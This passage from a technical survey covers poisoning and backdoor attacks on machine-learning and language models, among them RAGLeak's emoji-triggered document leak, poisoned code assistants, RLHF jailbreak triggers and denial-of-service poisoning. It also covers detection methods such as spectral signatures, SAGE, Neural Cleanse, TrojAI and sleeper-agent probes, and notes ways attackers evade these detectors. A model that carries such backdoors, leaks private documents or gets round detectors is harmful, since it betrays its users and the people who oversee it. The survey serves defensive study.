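Here g is how fast the loss rises with the unit's output. The attacker knows the original w and b, so they can recover the example by division:

x̂ = (w′ − w) / (b′ − b)

For example, if x̂ is (0.8, 0.3) and ηg is 10, the weights change by (−8, −3) and the bias changes by −10. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (0.8, 0.3) again.

Later examples would normally overwrite the stored one, so the training step that stores it must also close the trap. For any other input x, that step lowers the unit's sum w · x + b by ηg(x̂ · x + 1). If all inputs are non-negative and g is large and positive, the sum falls below zero, the unit outputs zero, and training no longer changes it. To make g large, the attacker amplifies the unit's output until it overrides the rest of the network and pushes the prediction towards an arbitrary class. With ten classes, that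 class is wrong about 90% of the time, and correcting the error produces the large g that closes the trap. If the class is right, the trap stays open and later examples make the stored one unreadable.

Feng and Tramèr used this method to recover recognisable greyscale images from a vision model and nearly perfect copies of questions from BERT, a text model. But the traps lowered accuracy, and traps that failed to close could ruin the fine-tuning. The published results come only from runs where this didn't happen. Feng and Tramèr also assume that the developer trains all the weights for a classification task, so their experiments don't show whether the traps work with LoRA. The attacker also has to see the fine-tuned weights. With query access alone, they recovered complete inputs only from simple networks, though they could tell with certainty whether a chosen record had been used.

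The closest attack that uses only inputs is to prompt a finished model to repeat text it has memorised. This recovers only what training happened to store, whereas a tampered model affects what gets stored, which no later input can do.

The traps also weaken a standard privacy protection. Under differential privacy, any one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 8 that factor is about 3,000. Some developers accept such a very loose limit because they expect real leaks to be much smaller. With tampered weights, the measured leakage came close to the limit.

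A second paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes tampered models that make membership inference on later fine-tuning data more precise. It recommends checksums from the original developer as a short-term remedy.

### Leaking documents from a private store

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation may show the model private documents that were never in its training data. The simplest way to steal them is to ask the model to repeat all the text it has just been given. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGLeak*, built a backdoor that makes the model return the retrieved documents in scrambled form when a question contains a particular emoji. The attacker then unscrambles them with another language model. The attacker has to supply the backdoored model and later be able to query the victim's system.

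The team tested three models of about 3 billion parameters each. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered text scored above 0.5 on a standard measure of overlap with the retrieved documents, so a partial copy could count.

| Private documents | Backdoor | One fixed prompt | Clean model, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 91–100% | 3–10% | 0–1% |
| Company emails | 58–73% | 32–58% | 0% |
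| Source code | 86–88% | 52–67% | 40–44% |

Clean models also score highly on source code because programs that do similar things often share a lot of text, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the 86–88%.

The poison made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, and most of the improvement came once the rate reached 20% to 40%. A dishonest supplier can easily use that much poison because they control the whole training set. Someone who slips examples into another developer's data usually can't, so the results provide little evidence about that kind of attacker.

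The comparison with prompting also favors the backdoor. The team tried only one fixed prompt, while an attacker could try many. They report that three leak detectors cut the backdoor's success by at most 10 percentage points, and that one of them blocked every rival attack. But that detector blocks any output with an overlap above 0.5, which is also the threshold for success, so it blocks any attack that succeeds by copying text openly. An attacker could also ask a clean model to scramble its answer, which the team didn't test. The backdoor's clearest advantage is that an emoji after an ordinary question looks less suspicious than a request to reveal documents. The backdoor also survived further fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates between 54% and 100%.

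### Insecure code from a trusted assistant

Code assistants are attractive targets because their output becomes part of other software. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) showed that poisoning could make code-completion models suggest insecure options with high confidence, and that an attacker could limit the effect to certain users.

A phrase that developers type anyway, such as the name of a common encryption function, can trigger a poisoned coding assistant, so the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are. An attacker who can only affect inputs might instead hide instructions in a file that the assistant reads, but this affects only projects that contain the file.

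*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional developers would notice flawed code suggested by a poisoned tool. Thirty developers worked on three programming tasks. Ten used a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. The table shows how many developers submitted code with each flaw and, in brackets, how many of them got it from the poisoned suggestion.

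| Flaw | Code generation | Code completion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Open to database injection | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Open to command injection | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Two of the four security specialists in the code-generation group accepted every poisoned suggestion. Many developers in the completion group copied code they found online instead of using the tool's suggestions.

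The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from that of using an assistant at all. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written with GitHub Copilot for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable without any attack. On the database task, developers without a tool did as badly as those with the poisoned code generator. But poisoning lets the attacker choose the flaw, and knowing which flaw to look for makes affected products easier to find.

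### A trigger that switches off refusals

An attacker who poisons a chatbot's training data can plant a trigger word that works like a password, which they can add to any harmful request to try to get an answer. Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted such a word in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. The usual way to get forbidden answers is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the chatbot's restrictions, which can take a lot of trial and error to find.

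Researchers have attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the attack, a malicious annotator writes harmful requests that end with a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. A clean one scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 conversations) lowered this to 42.5% for requests with the trigger. Poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%, but accuracy on ordinary requests hardly changed.

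The backdoor didn't carry over easily to the chatbot. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it appeared only when at least about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The attacker can't write or score the chatbot's answers during the chatbot's own training, so the chatbot has to produce harmful answers to requests with the trigger before the corrupted reward model can reinforce those answers. Poisoning 3% was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic, but the backdoor then had little effect on other topics.

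Rando and Tramèr think 5% is probably impractical. They also assume that nobody checks for malicious labels, that developers reuse the same requests in both stages, and that one annotator both writes the request and ranks the answers. Giving those two jobs to different people would make the attack harder. The attack could be easier against a developer who trains automatically on ratings from the public.

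### Slanted answers without a trigger

Some attackers want to influence what many people read, and a secret trigger would limit their reach, so they aim to change the model's answers to ordinary questions. They could attempt this without poisoning the model, by publishing false pages and hoping that a chatbot finds them when it searches, but poisoning can affect answers even when search is off.

It is uncertain whether the slant survives clean fine-tuning, because *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* and Graf and colleagues reached different results. Models that read images face a similar threat. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Shadowcast, an attack that poisons training so that a model shown ordinary images of one thing writes about another.

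### Slow and expensive models

Enough bad data can make a model useless for everyone, as the poisoned spam filter showed. The damage lasts until someone replaces or retrains the model, whereas a service overwhelmed with requests recovers when the requests stop.

A subtler attack leaves the answers correct but raises the cost of producing them. Some processors save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and neural networks often produce many zeros. Researchers first found individual inputs, called sponge examples, that produce fewer zeros and so use more energy. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), Cinà and colleagues built the same effect into the model. In simplified form, the attacker's training updates try to:

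choose θ to minimise (prediction loss) − λ × (number of non-zero values inside the network)

The first term keeps the model accurate, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to wasting energy. If a clean layer produces 400 non-zero values out of 1,000 and the poisoned one produces 900, the processor has 2.25 times as many values to handle. Cinà and colleagues found that the attack could almost eliminate the savings from hardware that skips zeros, though it has little effect on other hardware. It increases the energy needed to process every ordinary input, while a sponge example affects only the request that contains it. Sponge poisoning is a form of model poisoning because the attacker needs control of some training updates.

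An attacker can waste computing resources by making a language model write too much. Language models generate one token at a time until they produce an end marker, and Li and colleagues describe altered images that delay this marker. Poisoning can make ordinary text prompts have a similar effect. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one poisoned example, submitted through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $1, made GPT-4o repeat itself for up to 16,000 tokens. Before poisoning, its responses to requests for endless repetition stopped after about 500 tokens. An operator can contain this attack by setting a lower limit on output length.

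### When prompt injection is cheaper

The table compares these attacks with the nearest ones that only use inputs.

| Property | Influence on training | Later input | Input-only counterpart | Strongest measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Mislabelled copies of a known record | A query about that record | Membership inference | Finds 59% of training photos instead of 7%, with 0.1% false alarms |
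| Confidentiality | Tampered pretrained weights | None, if the attacker can read the fine-tuned weights | Prompting for memorised data | Recognisable images and nearly perfect sentences |
| Confidentiality | Fine-tuning data with 40% poison | A question with an emoji | Asking for the retrieved text | 100% success on medical conversations, against 10% for one prompt |
| Integrity | Examples of insecure code | An ordinary coding request | Instructions hidden in a file | 9 of 10 developers accepted the same flaw |
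| Integrity | 5% of feedback data | A harmful request with the trigger | Jailbreak prompt | Harmful answers on topics the poison didn't cover |
| Integrity | False or one-sided text | An ordinary question | False pages found by search | 4.8% more harmful medical content from 0.001% of tokens |
| Availability | Misleading spam | Legitimate email | Flooding the service | 1% of training messages made a spam filter useless |
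| Availability | One example of endless output | A request to repeat something | Input that delays the end marker | 16,000 tokens instead of 500 |

For many of these goals, an attacker would do better to start with prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that a model reads. They can see the result and try again within minutes, without training or distributing anything. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools to AI agents through one common standard, so there are many places to plant such text. In the RAGLeak experiment, a single simple prompt recovered company emails in up to 58% of attempts. Using a poisoned model raised that to 73%, but few attackers would train and distribute a model for that gain.

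Poisoning makes more sense when the attacker can't reach the deployed system. A company may run a model on an internal network and let it read only trusted files, so an outsider can't inject instructions. A poisoned model can still act if employees supply the trigger, as in the agent backdoor that responded to file paths containing the company's name. The attacker also needs a way to benefit without a reply from the model, such as a flaw in software that the company later sells.

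The number of victims matters too. Suppose poisoning costs F once and works on a share p of the N organisations that adopt the model, while injection costs c per organisation and works on a share q. Poisoning costs less per success when:

N > Fq / (cp)

If poisoning a model costs $1,000 and works on half of its adopters, while injection costs $5 per target and works on a quarter, poisoning costs less per successful attack only when the model has more than 100 adopters. It may have none, because the attacker usually can't make anyone use it. One injected web page can also reach many systems, which lowers the cost of injection per target and makes poisoning harder to justify.

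A third reason to use poisoning is that it can do things prompt injection can't, such as making a model store chosen parts of a customer's future fine-tuning data. Poisoning may also be easy for an insider or a dishonest supplier, who already has the access it requires.

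## Finding poisoned data and backdoored models

The usual way to check a model is to run it on a set of test inputs and count its mistakes. This measures how well the model performs its task, but it rarely reveals a backdoor, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the inputs.

Suppose the trigger appears in one in a million of the inputs a tester might draw. The chance that n random tests include it at least once is:

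1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

For 10,000 tests, this comes to about 1%. The tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance, and would then have to notice one odd answer among them. If the trigger works only 2% of the time, the chance that 10,000 tests reveal the backdoor falls to about 0.02%. A trigger made of random characters may never appear in ordinary text, in which case no number of random tests will reveal the backdoor. So it is unsurprising that the backdoored command-line agents scored as well on benchmarks as clean ones.

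Defenders can look for other evidence in the training data, inside the trained model, or in its inputs and outputs during use.

### Outliers in the training data

Poisoned examples often have something in common that clean examples lack. Spectral signatures, a method published by Tran, Li and Madry in 2018, looks for it in the features φ(x) that a network computes for each example:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the features of every example in one class.
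2. Subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction v in which the features vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average in that direction, and remove those with the highest scores.

score(x) = ((φ(x) − average) · v)²

If a share ρ of the examples are poisons that lie a distance d from the clean ones, they add ρ(1 − ρ)d² to the variance in that direction. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the examples are poisons 10 units away. The variance in the direction of the poisons rises to 5.75, so that direction becomes v. The poisons then score about 90, and a typical clean example scores about 1.

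The method assumes that the poisons lie close together and far from the clean data. If the attacker gets them to within 2 units of the clean data, the variance rises only to 1.19. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, so v might then reflect an ordinary difference, such as whether a photo was taken indoors. The method would then remove the wrong images. A later version, SPECTRE, first estimates how clean data vary and rescales the features so that this variation is equal in all directions.

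Han and colleagues tested SPECTRE and several other filters on four clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10, each poisoning 1% of the training images. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after filtering and retraining.

| Backdoor | No filter | SPECTRE | Activation clustering | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 90% | 89% | 7% | 27% |
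| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 56% | 94% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 76% | 94% | 7% | 34% |

Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and discards the smaller one. It worked best against Narcissus but did almost nothing against the Wicked attacks, in which the attacker carefully chooses which images to poison. FLARE stopped nearly all the attacks, but it discarded so much clean data that the model's accuracy on clean inputs fell from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

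### Comparing images with known poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues developed, starts from a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. In the main tests there were 22 of these, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on a separate set of photos computes the features, and SAGE estimates the probability that a new image is poisoned:

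p = (sum of e^(τs) over the verified poisons) / (sum of e^(τs) over all verified images)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the features of the new image and those of a verified one, and τ sets how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if p is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Then p is 0.83, so SAGE removes it. If the attacker can lower the similarity to the poisons to 0.75, p falls to 0.41 and SAGE keeps the image.

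Against three attacks that each target one chosen photo, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It reduced the attacks' success rates, which had been as high as 100%, to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but these made up only about 0.6% to 1% of all the clean images.

The same error rates would have different consequences in a web corpus. Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned. A filter that catches 96% of poisons and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would remove 240 poisons and about a million clean documents. Losing 1% of its text would probably not matter much to a developer, but nobody could check a million flagged documents to find out whether an attack had taken place.

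A filter can weaken an attack without finding every poison. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%. Finding the first two poisons may be the hardest part, since professional annotators miss most clean-label poisons. The choice of clean examples also matters. When the team picked them at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

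Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE against an attacker who knows about it. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, but that this would probably make each one less effective.

### When every example is innocent

Suppose an attacker gives a lender 500 genuine records of people in one town who failed to repay their loans, and leaves out everyone there who did repay. A model trained on these records will learn that people from that town are bad risks. Every record is true, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time has no reason to reject any. The harm comes from the proportions, which the reviewer could check by comparing the town's default rate in the data with the rate in another source.

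The 90 harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography are a similar case. Approving whole datasets separately isn't enough either, because clean data from one source can activate poison from another, as happened in the dilution study. The developer therefore has to test a model trained on the final mixture, again without knowing the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, but they can search the model itself for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class:

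choose a mask m and a pattern Δ to minimise (loss on the patched images, all labelled as that class) + λ × (size of m)

The mask determines which pixels change, the pattern determines their new values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. In a clean model, the patch usually has to cover a fair amount of the picture, but a planted trigger allows a smaller one to work. If nine classes need patches of around 60 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

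This assumes the trigger is small and works on almost any image. An attacker can evade it with a trigger spread faintly across the whole image, or one that works only on certain kinds of image.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a competition in which entrants tried to reconstruct 16 triggers planted in an image network. A hundred people then tried to identify each reconstruction from eight options, and their success depended heavily on the type of trigger. With one of the better entries, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face, but only 5% recognised triggers that gave the whole picture the texture of elephant skin or wood grain, which is worse than guessing.

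Searching for a backdoor's trigger is harder in text than in images because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested PICCOLO, a method that suggests likely triggers, on language models whose backdoors required several strings to appear together. A second model learned from the results to recognise prompts that set off the backdoor. It reached 95% accuracy when the trigger had up to eight strings, but usually didn't when it had ten, even with 10,000 examples. An attacker can therefore make a trigger harder to reconstruct by making it more complicated, although planting it then takes more poisoned data.

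### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for open language models, announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, including the poison, and the scanner relies on this. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it tries to get the model to reproduce memorised poison and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, which determines how much each part of a prompt influences the others. The user doesn't need to retrain the model or know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

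Microsoft claims the scanner has a low false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). On models trained to write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six cases. The scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee.

A trigger based on meaning may leave much less to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test covered one step on one model, so it doesn't give a detection rate for the whole scanner.

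The defender may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker can train the model to ignore words that are merely similar to the trigger, which would remove this advantage.

### What TrojAI found

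TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, was the largest public test of backdoor detectors. Research teams wrote detectors, and NIST ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors and, later, large language models. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

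The teams developed two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when known clean and backdoored models were available for comparison. In large models, the oddities became too faint to detect. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

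The programme measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In a 2024 round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. The testers then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst score was close to 0.5. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

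Twelve models is a small sample, but the result suggests that an attacker who needs only a few successes could easily adapt by planting a less reliable trigger, such as the rare string in the command-line agents. A detector's perfect score on highly reliable triggers is little evidence that it would catch a less reliable one.

The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass. A reconstructed trigger is therefore not proof of an attack, although someone could still exploit the shortcut. Detectors built for one kind of model needed a lot of work before they were useful on another.

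Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models. The perfect scores are largely compatible with this claim, because the concern is the huge number of possible prompts and triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which are much harder to search for than a fixed phrase that works reliably.

### Reading a model's activations

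A defender can also wait for the trigger to arrive and look for its effect inside the model. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A linear probe turns the activations h at one layer into a probability that the backdoor is active:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The defender trains w and b on activations from normal and triggered prompts.

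In TrojAI's language-model round, the best probe for each backdoor averaged an AUC of 0.935, with a median of 0.993. The signal was usually present before the fifth of the model's 32 layers. The average AUC was 0.998 for models trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point, so an attacker can weaken this kind of probe by delaying the response.

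These probes were trained on prompts containing the real trigger, which a defender wouldn't normally have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more useful result from backdoored "sleeper agent" models. Probes trained on general pairs of contrasting statements, with no information about the trigger, reached an AUC above 0.99 when detecting whether a model was about to misbehave. Such probes may not work on other families of models, or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid a known probe.

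Some backdoors also change the signal a defender might look for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss the triggered request.

Finding features that detect a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily show how to switch off the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had a planted trigger, which made them continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't always control the change of language. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

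### Monitoring inputs and outputs

Some monitors work without access to a model's activations. STRIP, an early method for images, blends each incoming picture with several others and records how the classification changes. A clean picture of a dog mixed with pictures of cars and birds should get a variety of labels. If a trigger overrides everything else in the picture, the label stays the same. STRIP measures this variety as entropy:

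H = −(sum of pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all classes)

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. With ten equally likely classes, H is about 3.3 bits. If one class has a probability of 99% and the other nine split the rest equally, H is about 0.1, so the monitor would flag the picture. The operator chooses the cut-off, and a higher one catches more triggers but also rejects more clean pictures. An attacker can try to avoid detection with a trigger that stops working when the picture is blended with another.

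For language models, the simplest input monitor looks for text that seems out of place. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that this can reveal inserted words or character strings, but that newer triggers use natural phrases that fit the conversation. It cites AutoBackdoor, which uses AI agents to write trigger phrases that evade detectors built on GPT models. A filter can't simply block phrases that people need for their work, such as a file path containing their company's name.

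Inspecting each part of an input separately isn't enough either. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation. The survey by Li and colleagues includes a similar attack on models that process both images and text, in which harmless-looking signals in the image and the text have an effect only when they appear together.

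An output monitor can catch a backdoored model without detecting the trigger, provided it can recognise the harmful output. An operator can block a command that downloads and runs an unknown program, no matter what caused the agent to issue it. A subtle security flaw or a slanted product recommendation is harder to catch because clean models produce these too. An attacker can also disguise the output, as the RAGLeak backdoor did by scrambling the documents it returned. Stricter rules catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work, and the false-alarm rate depends heavily on what the system is for.

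### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for a trace that the attacker might be able to remove. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could remove every trace that a computer could find in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount.

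Their first construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's decision when the signature is valid. Only someone with the private key can produce valid signatures, so the bank can't find an application on which the backdoored model and the original differ, however it chooses its tests.

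This is black-box undetectability, which applies to a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. A tester who could read the weights might still notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

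White-box undetectability is much stronger. Even with the full model and its training data, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

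Goldwasser and colleagues also built a version for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption. They didn't show that the white-box result extends to networks whose layers are all trained, such as large language models. The backdoor is "undetectable" only to someone inspecting the model, and company records or an insider could still reveal it. In the random Fourier features version, a captured input could also reveal it, because anyone who compares one altered input with the original can work out the key. A customer could prevent this version of the attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying the rest of the training.

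### Why poisoned labels are easier to expose

An attacker who can only poison data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would not produce undetectable backdoors, and Kaneko proved a related result for backdoors planted through the labels of poisoned examples. To plant one, the attacker has to train the model to tell triggered inputs from others, so the training procedure must be able to learn the trigger rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn the rule. The attacker can't plant a backdoor this way if its trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples.

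Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows how accurately each side's models classified new lists after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 50% for guessing.

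| Trigger rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly, so they had memorised many of the lists without learning the rule.

The result assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are usually the hardest thing to get. It also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights, control the random numbers or optimise the poisoned inputs.

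### When a defender can succeed

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an attacker who can change the model in any way, but gave the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to decide whether a model has a backdoor, only whether a particular input is activating one. They described this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier f.
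2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a classifier f* that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The results depend on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose it in advance could make defence impossible. They therefore don't cover an attacker who picks a convenient phrase.

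A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, where VC is the VC dimension. This measures how flexible a type of classifier is: it is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers of that type can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender trains new classifiers on small random samples of the suspect model's answers and has them vote on the suspicious input. Most samples contain none of the altered answers, so the new classifiers tend to give the original answer. If the result of the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

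The guarantee is weak for large networks because their VC dimension generally grows at least as fast as their number of parameters. With a billion parameters, ε would have to be far below one in a billion, so the guarantee would not cover a trigger that affects one input in a million.

The defender also has to finish in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is possible for any type of classifier that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. Some types, such as decision trees, have an even faster method. In a decision tree, an input goes through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the tree has 1,000 leaves, and the attacker can change its answer on at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs (about one in a trillion).

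Let d be the number of tests the original tree applies to the trigger, and d* the number the backdoored tree applies. The change also affects every input that gives the same results on all those tests. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(d + d*) of the total, so d + d* must be at least 40, and one of the trees must apply at least 20 tests. The original tree is unlikely to apply that many, because a tree with 1,000 leaves applies 20 or more tests to at most 0.1% of random inputs. A defender who rejects any input that takes 20 or more tests will therefore miss the trigger at most 0.1% of the time and reject at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

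Christiano and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat any efficient defence if the classifier can be an arbitrary Boolean circuit of reasonable size, meaning a network of simple logic gates. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent versions it came from. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence works for all neural networks. One could still exist for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists even for shallow circuits.

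## Threat modelling when the model can be tampered with

Threat modelling means working out how someone could attack a system before anyone does. Engineers usually draw the system's components and the data that passes between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where something crosses from one party's control to another's, and ask what an attacker could do at each one. This works well for ordinary software, but it relies on assumptions that don't hold for learned models.

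One assumption in threat modelling is that someone can read the code. A reviewer can find the lines that determine how a program handles a wrong password. But a model's response to a bug report comes from billions of parameters acting together, so there are no equivalent lines to read.

Conventional analysis also treats data as inert. A comment stored in a database doesn't run unless a bug allows it, so reviewers concentrate on the code that handles the comment. But training data shapes a model's behaviour, so a document in a training set has some of the power of a code change, though few developers review it as carefully.

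Engineers also expect a component to stay the same until someone installs a new version. A model changes whenever its developer retrains it, and two training runs on the same data can produce different models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) names this non-determinism as one reason conventional supply-chain defences fall short. It also names behavioural coupling, where changing one part alters how others behave, and multi-parent lineage, where one model can descend from several models and datasets.

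The old assumptions still hold for much of the system, because login pages, file permissions and the program that sends prompts to the model are ordinary software. The model file also stays fixed between updates, so an operator can hash it. The analysis below therefore supplements a conventional threat model.

### The procedure

1. List everything that can change the parameters or the calculation that uses them.
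2. Record who can write to each item, and when.
3. Trace inherited models and datasets back to their sources.
4. Pair each way of influencing training with the input that would exploit it.
5. Write down what the model is permitted to do.
6. Place a check at each trust boundary.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) offers a useful inventory for the list in step 1, including training text, preference logs, fine-tuning adapters, saved weights, gradient updates, software libraries and the databases that track experiments. Spring and colleagues add the benchmark data that operators use to monitor a deployed model. An attacker who tampers with this data can make a healthy model appear to be getting worse, and the owner may then pay for unnecessary retraining.

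Spring and colleagues point out that someone who can write to a file can normally change it in any way they like. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker controls the whole of any item they can write to, and to ask how many such items they could get into the training set.

### A coding agent trained on bug reports

Suppose a software company downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it on public bug reports paired with the fixes the projects accepted. When a report has no accepted fix, a larger "teacher" model tries to repair the bug, and the company adds the successful repairs to the training data. The company then quantises the model and uses it as an agent that reads new bug reports, edits code, runs tests and submits changes. It repeats the fine-tuning every three months.

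*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiments. It attacked agents that served retail and airline customers or browsed websites, so its figures are only a rough guide to coding agents. The planted behaviour was to send private information to the attacker's server.

Anyone with a free account can file a bug report on most public projects and usually edit their report later. An attacker can do this until the company takes its copy, and gets another chance three months later. Filing a report doesn't let the attacker choose the fix, because a project maintainer decides what to accept. But an attacker who runs their own public project can write both the report and the fix.

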